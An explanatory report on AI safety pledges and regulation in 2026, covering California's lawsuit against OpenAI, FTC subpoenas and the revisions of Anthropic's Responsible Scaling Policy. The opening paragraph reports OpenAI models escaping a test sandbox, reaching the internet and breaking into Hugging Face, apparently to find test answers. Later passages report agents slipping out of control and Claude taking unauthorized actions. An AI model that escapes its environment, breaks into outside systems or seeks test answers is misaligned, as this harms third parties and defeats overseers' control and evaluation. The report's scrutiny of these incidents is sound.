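California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' escape from a test environment in July, not over the missing tiers. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the test answers.

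SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Any required report would go to the state rather than the public. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed.

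California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older and broader laws, the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. A good part of the case concerns OpenAI's promises. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, that these assurances were misleading, and that the company did not follow its own internal policies. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details of all the incidents.

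These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes their main point. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other companies may well have trouble controlling their models, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

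The Federal Trade Commission is using similar powers at the national level. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had demanded documents from both companies in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices whether or not a company has a safety framework. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine had identified this route when the companies signed the White House list in 2023. The subpoenas only seek evidence, and the agency has not established that either company deceived anyone.

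### Complying by promising less

Laws that hold companies to their own safety plans give them a reason to word those plans carefully. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company adopts a plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must simply not violate it or lie about it. The Attorney General can enforce a promise to run a particular test by a particular date far more easily than a promise to take appropriate measures.

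When the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding. OpenAI has since designated a separate document for California's SB 53. That document is, by its own description, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. OpenAI may have separated the two because California and the European Union ask for particular kinds of paperwork, but the separation probably makes its more ambitious promises harder to enforce under SB 53 than its modest ones.

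OpenAI can also rewrite its modest commitments. It allows itself up to 30 days after a material change to its governance framework to publish the change and the reasons for it. California's SB 53 requires thresholds but makes risk tiers optional, so under that law OpenAI could end the dispute by assigning tiers in its next system card or by deleting them from the framework. The company has some reason to keep them, because the framework is also meant to satisfy the European Union's code of practice, which calls for tiers.

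## Promises to pause when safeguards fall short

Keeping a promise to pause hurts a company more than keeping a promise to publish a document, because a company that stops training or releasing models loses sales and a rival may overtake it. Anthropic made the first detailed promise of this kind in 2023. It gave up most of that promise in February 2026, but still held back several models later that year.

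### What Anthropic first promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own. Anthropic would then need security that could stop criminals from stealing the model's weights. Before release, expert testers would also have to try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from the model. If Anthropic could build such models before it could meet these requirements, it would pause training or delay release until it could meet them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

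Anthropic allowed itself one narrow exception. It might loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments and, as far as possible, making its case in public. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and in a footnote Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's safety level merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous.

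Version 2.0, of October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

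With that version, Anthropic also admitted to four small failures to follow the first one, listed on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin. These failures broke parts of the policy, though Anthropic judged the risk minimal and the three-day delay can hardly have mattered. Anthropic responded to the late tests by requiring them every six months instead of every three.

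The ASL-3 standard took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, the company had narrowed the standard's security requirements. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) does not require protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have standing access to the systems that handle model weights or can request temporary access. The policy had previously excluded explicitly only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but given the timing, Anthropic may well have been unable to meet the earlier requirement. The pledge counts as revised rather than broken because Anthropic announced the change before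 the standard took effect.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy still included the commitment to pause. If a model needed ASL-3 security that the company could not yet provide, Anthropic had to stop training any model that was equally or more capable. Anthropic dropped this rule in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

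| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed: general pause | Stop training stronger models until the required security is in place | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Removed: security against theft by states | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Kept: safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or stronger |
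| Kept: internal oversight | A responsible officer and a channel for staff to report breaches | The same |
| Added: Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public safety goals, which Anthropic grades but does not treat as firm commitments |
| Added: Risk Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report every three to six months covering all public models, with outside review in some cases |

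Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors and concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress in one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, until its own are as good. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one rival lacks strong safeguards, which is probably the most likely case.

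*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that some of the new policy's recommendations for the industry were promises Anthropic made alone in the old policy. Anthropic changed them openly and, by its own account, before any model had reached the thresholds where they would have mattered, so this report counts them as revised rather than broken. The company has since made smaller amendments, reaching version 3.4 of the policy in July 2026. One of them clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

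### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other companies had already tied their promises to their rivals' conduct. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that lowering the requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

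In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model neared a threshold before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025, Google added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Meta's framework, published the same month, set the threshold for stopping development at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That wording could exempt a model if a rival's model already offered the same help.

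### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic mainly argues for the rewrite by pointing to its rivals. If careful companies stop and others continue, it says, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected to face this dilemma, though it concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen".

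Defenders of the rewrite also argue that a company that must stop when it crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit crossing it. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Two weeks before version 3.0, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out took judgements "more subjective than we would like". The first Risk Report reached the same conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model, and said the report did not adequately support it. However, Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without being certain that its models needed them, so a company may still act on a threshold that brings burdensome requirements.

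The rewrite was also more honest than some alternatives. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily. Instead, it admitted that it might not be able to meet strict levels alone, citing the RAND Corporation's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

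Critics reply that Anthropic had presented the original promise as a real constraint. The 2023 policy called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints", and that October an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Promises like this one presumably helped Anthropic to hire, since Dario Amodei says that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Commenters on the forum LessWrong also argued that Anthropic's new promises deserve less trust.

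Another objection is that rivals will follow Anthropic in weakening their pledges. Google and OpenAI added their competitor clauses a year before version 3.0, so it did not prompt those clauses, though Anthropic had introduced its own broader exception before either company. Anthropic also claims that its first policy encouraged both companies to adopt similar ones within months. If it has that much influence, version 3.0 could lead rivals to weaken their policies too.

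### What Anthropic did under the new policy

The firmest new promise was to publish Risk Reports on schedule, and Anthropic has kept it so far. The first came out with version 3.0 in February. The second followed on 14 August, a few days before the six-month deadline, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That report also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. If the gap allowed uses that the ASL-3 standard covered, the company had been breaking one of its firmest promises.

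Anthropic has had mixed results with the goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early. In 24 comparisons with the best entries from human bounty hunters, the system won 23 and tied one. Anthropic postponed the first phase of a security project from May to September, then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the work, although it had not focused on the planned physical security controls. On 19 October it retired a set of alignment goals that had been due on 1 October, admitting that it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than intended. This would count as breaking an ordinary promise, but Anthropic had said from the start that roadmap goals were not hard commitments.

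Some of the year's most visible restraint was not required by any pledge. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking, and in June it released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards. Version 2.2 of its policy listed hacking only as an ability to keep under review, and version 3.0 has no threshold for it.

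Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down again after their models broke into outside systems during tests that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work under new safeguards by September. Anthropic's policy did not require the pause. OpenAI reportedly halted a training run in August. The April 2025 version of its framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" level, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating for cybersecurity in September. That rule may therefore have required the halt, but outsiders cannot tell. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also introduced monitoring that automatically pauses a model's activity if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

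### A threshold without a pause

The new policy faced its hardest test on 10 November, when Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI research. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this finding on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones.

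Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic was already past the threshold in mid-July. METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. Other outsiders can't assess the dispute because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

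Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed at least security against theft by states before training a model that dramatically accelerated AI research, unless it invoked the exception for reckless rivals. Version 3.0 does not require a pause when a model is found to accelerate research this much. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments and better internal testing for jailbreaks. Its Risk Reports must cover the results, subject to outside review. Anthropic also promises to delay when it is in the lead, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It could hardly have had that evidence while OpenAI and Google were releasing strong models every few weeks.

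The finding supports the argument that companies will more readily admit crossing a threshold if doing so doesn't force them to stop. It also counts against Mowshowitz's prediction in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. But Anthropic made the admission easier by giving up a substantial constraint, since its policy no longer stops it from building the models the threshold was about.

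### The delays of 30 November

Twenty days later, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down after all. Press reports tended to describe three separate measures as a single six-week delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on the second and third measures.

- Training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted this. No pledge required it.
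- Release. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. If the weak ones were those for chemical and biological weapons, its promise to keep up ASL-3 protections may have required the pause. If they were for hacking, it had made no such promise.
- Internal use. Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The policy requires it to report on the risks of some internal models, but not to restrict them in this way.

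These delays weaken the claim that a company will slow down only if a pledge or a law makes it. They are also in some tension with Anthropic's argument in June, reported by Quartz (2026), that a pause by a single lab would just change who leads. But six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause Anthropic was rejecting then, and it is too early to tell whether the delay weakened its position against competitors. Its shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

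A voluntary delay also lacks the preset condition for resuming that made the 2023 promise valuable. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the company to decide how much progress is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Nobody outside the company could check whether it was keeping that promise, because the promise depends on what its leaders believe.

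Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, concludes from the companies' retreats that voluntary pledges fail unless the law backs them. Anthropic sees more value in them as drafts for legislation, and says its policy helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. That claim is fair for the duty to publish a safety framework, but SB 53 does not contain the promise to pause. Amodei now wants Congress to go further and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model helps build its successor. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.
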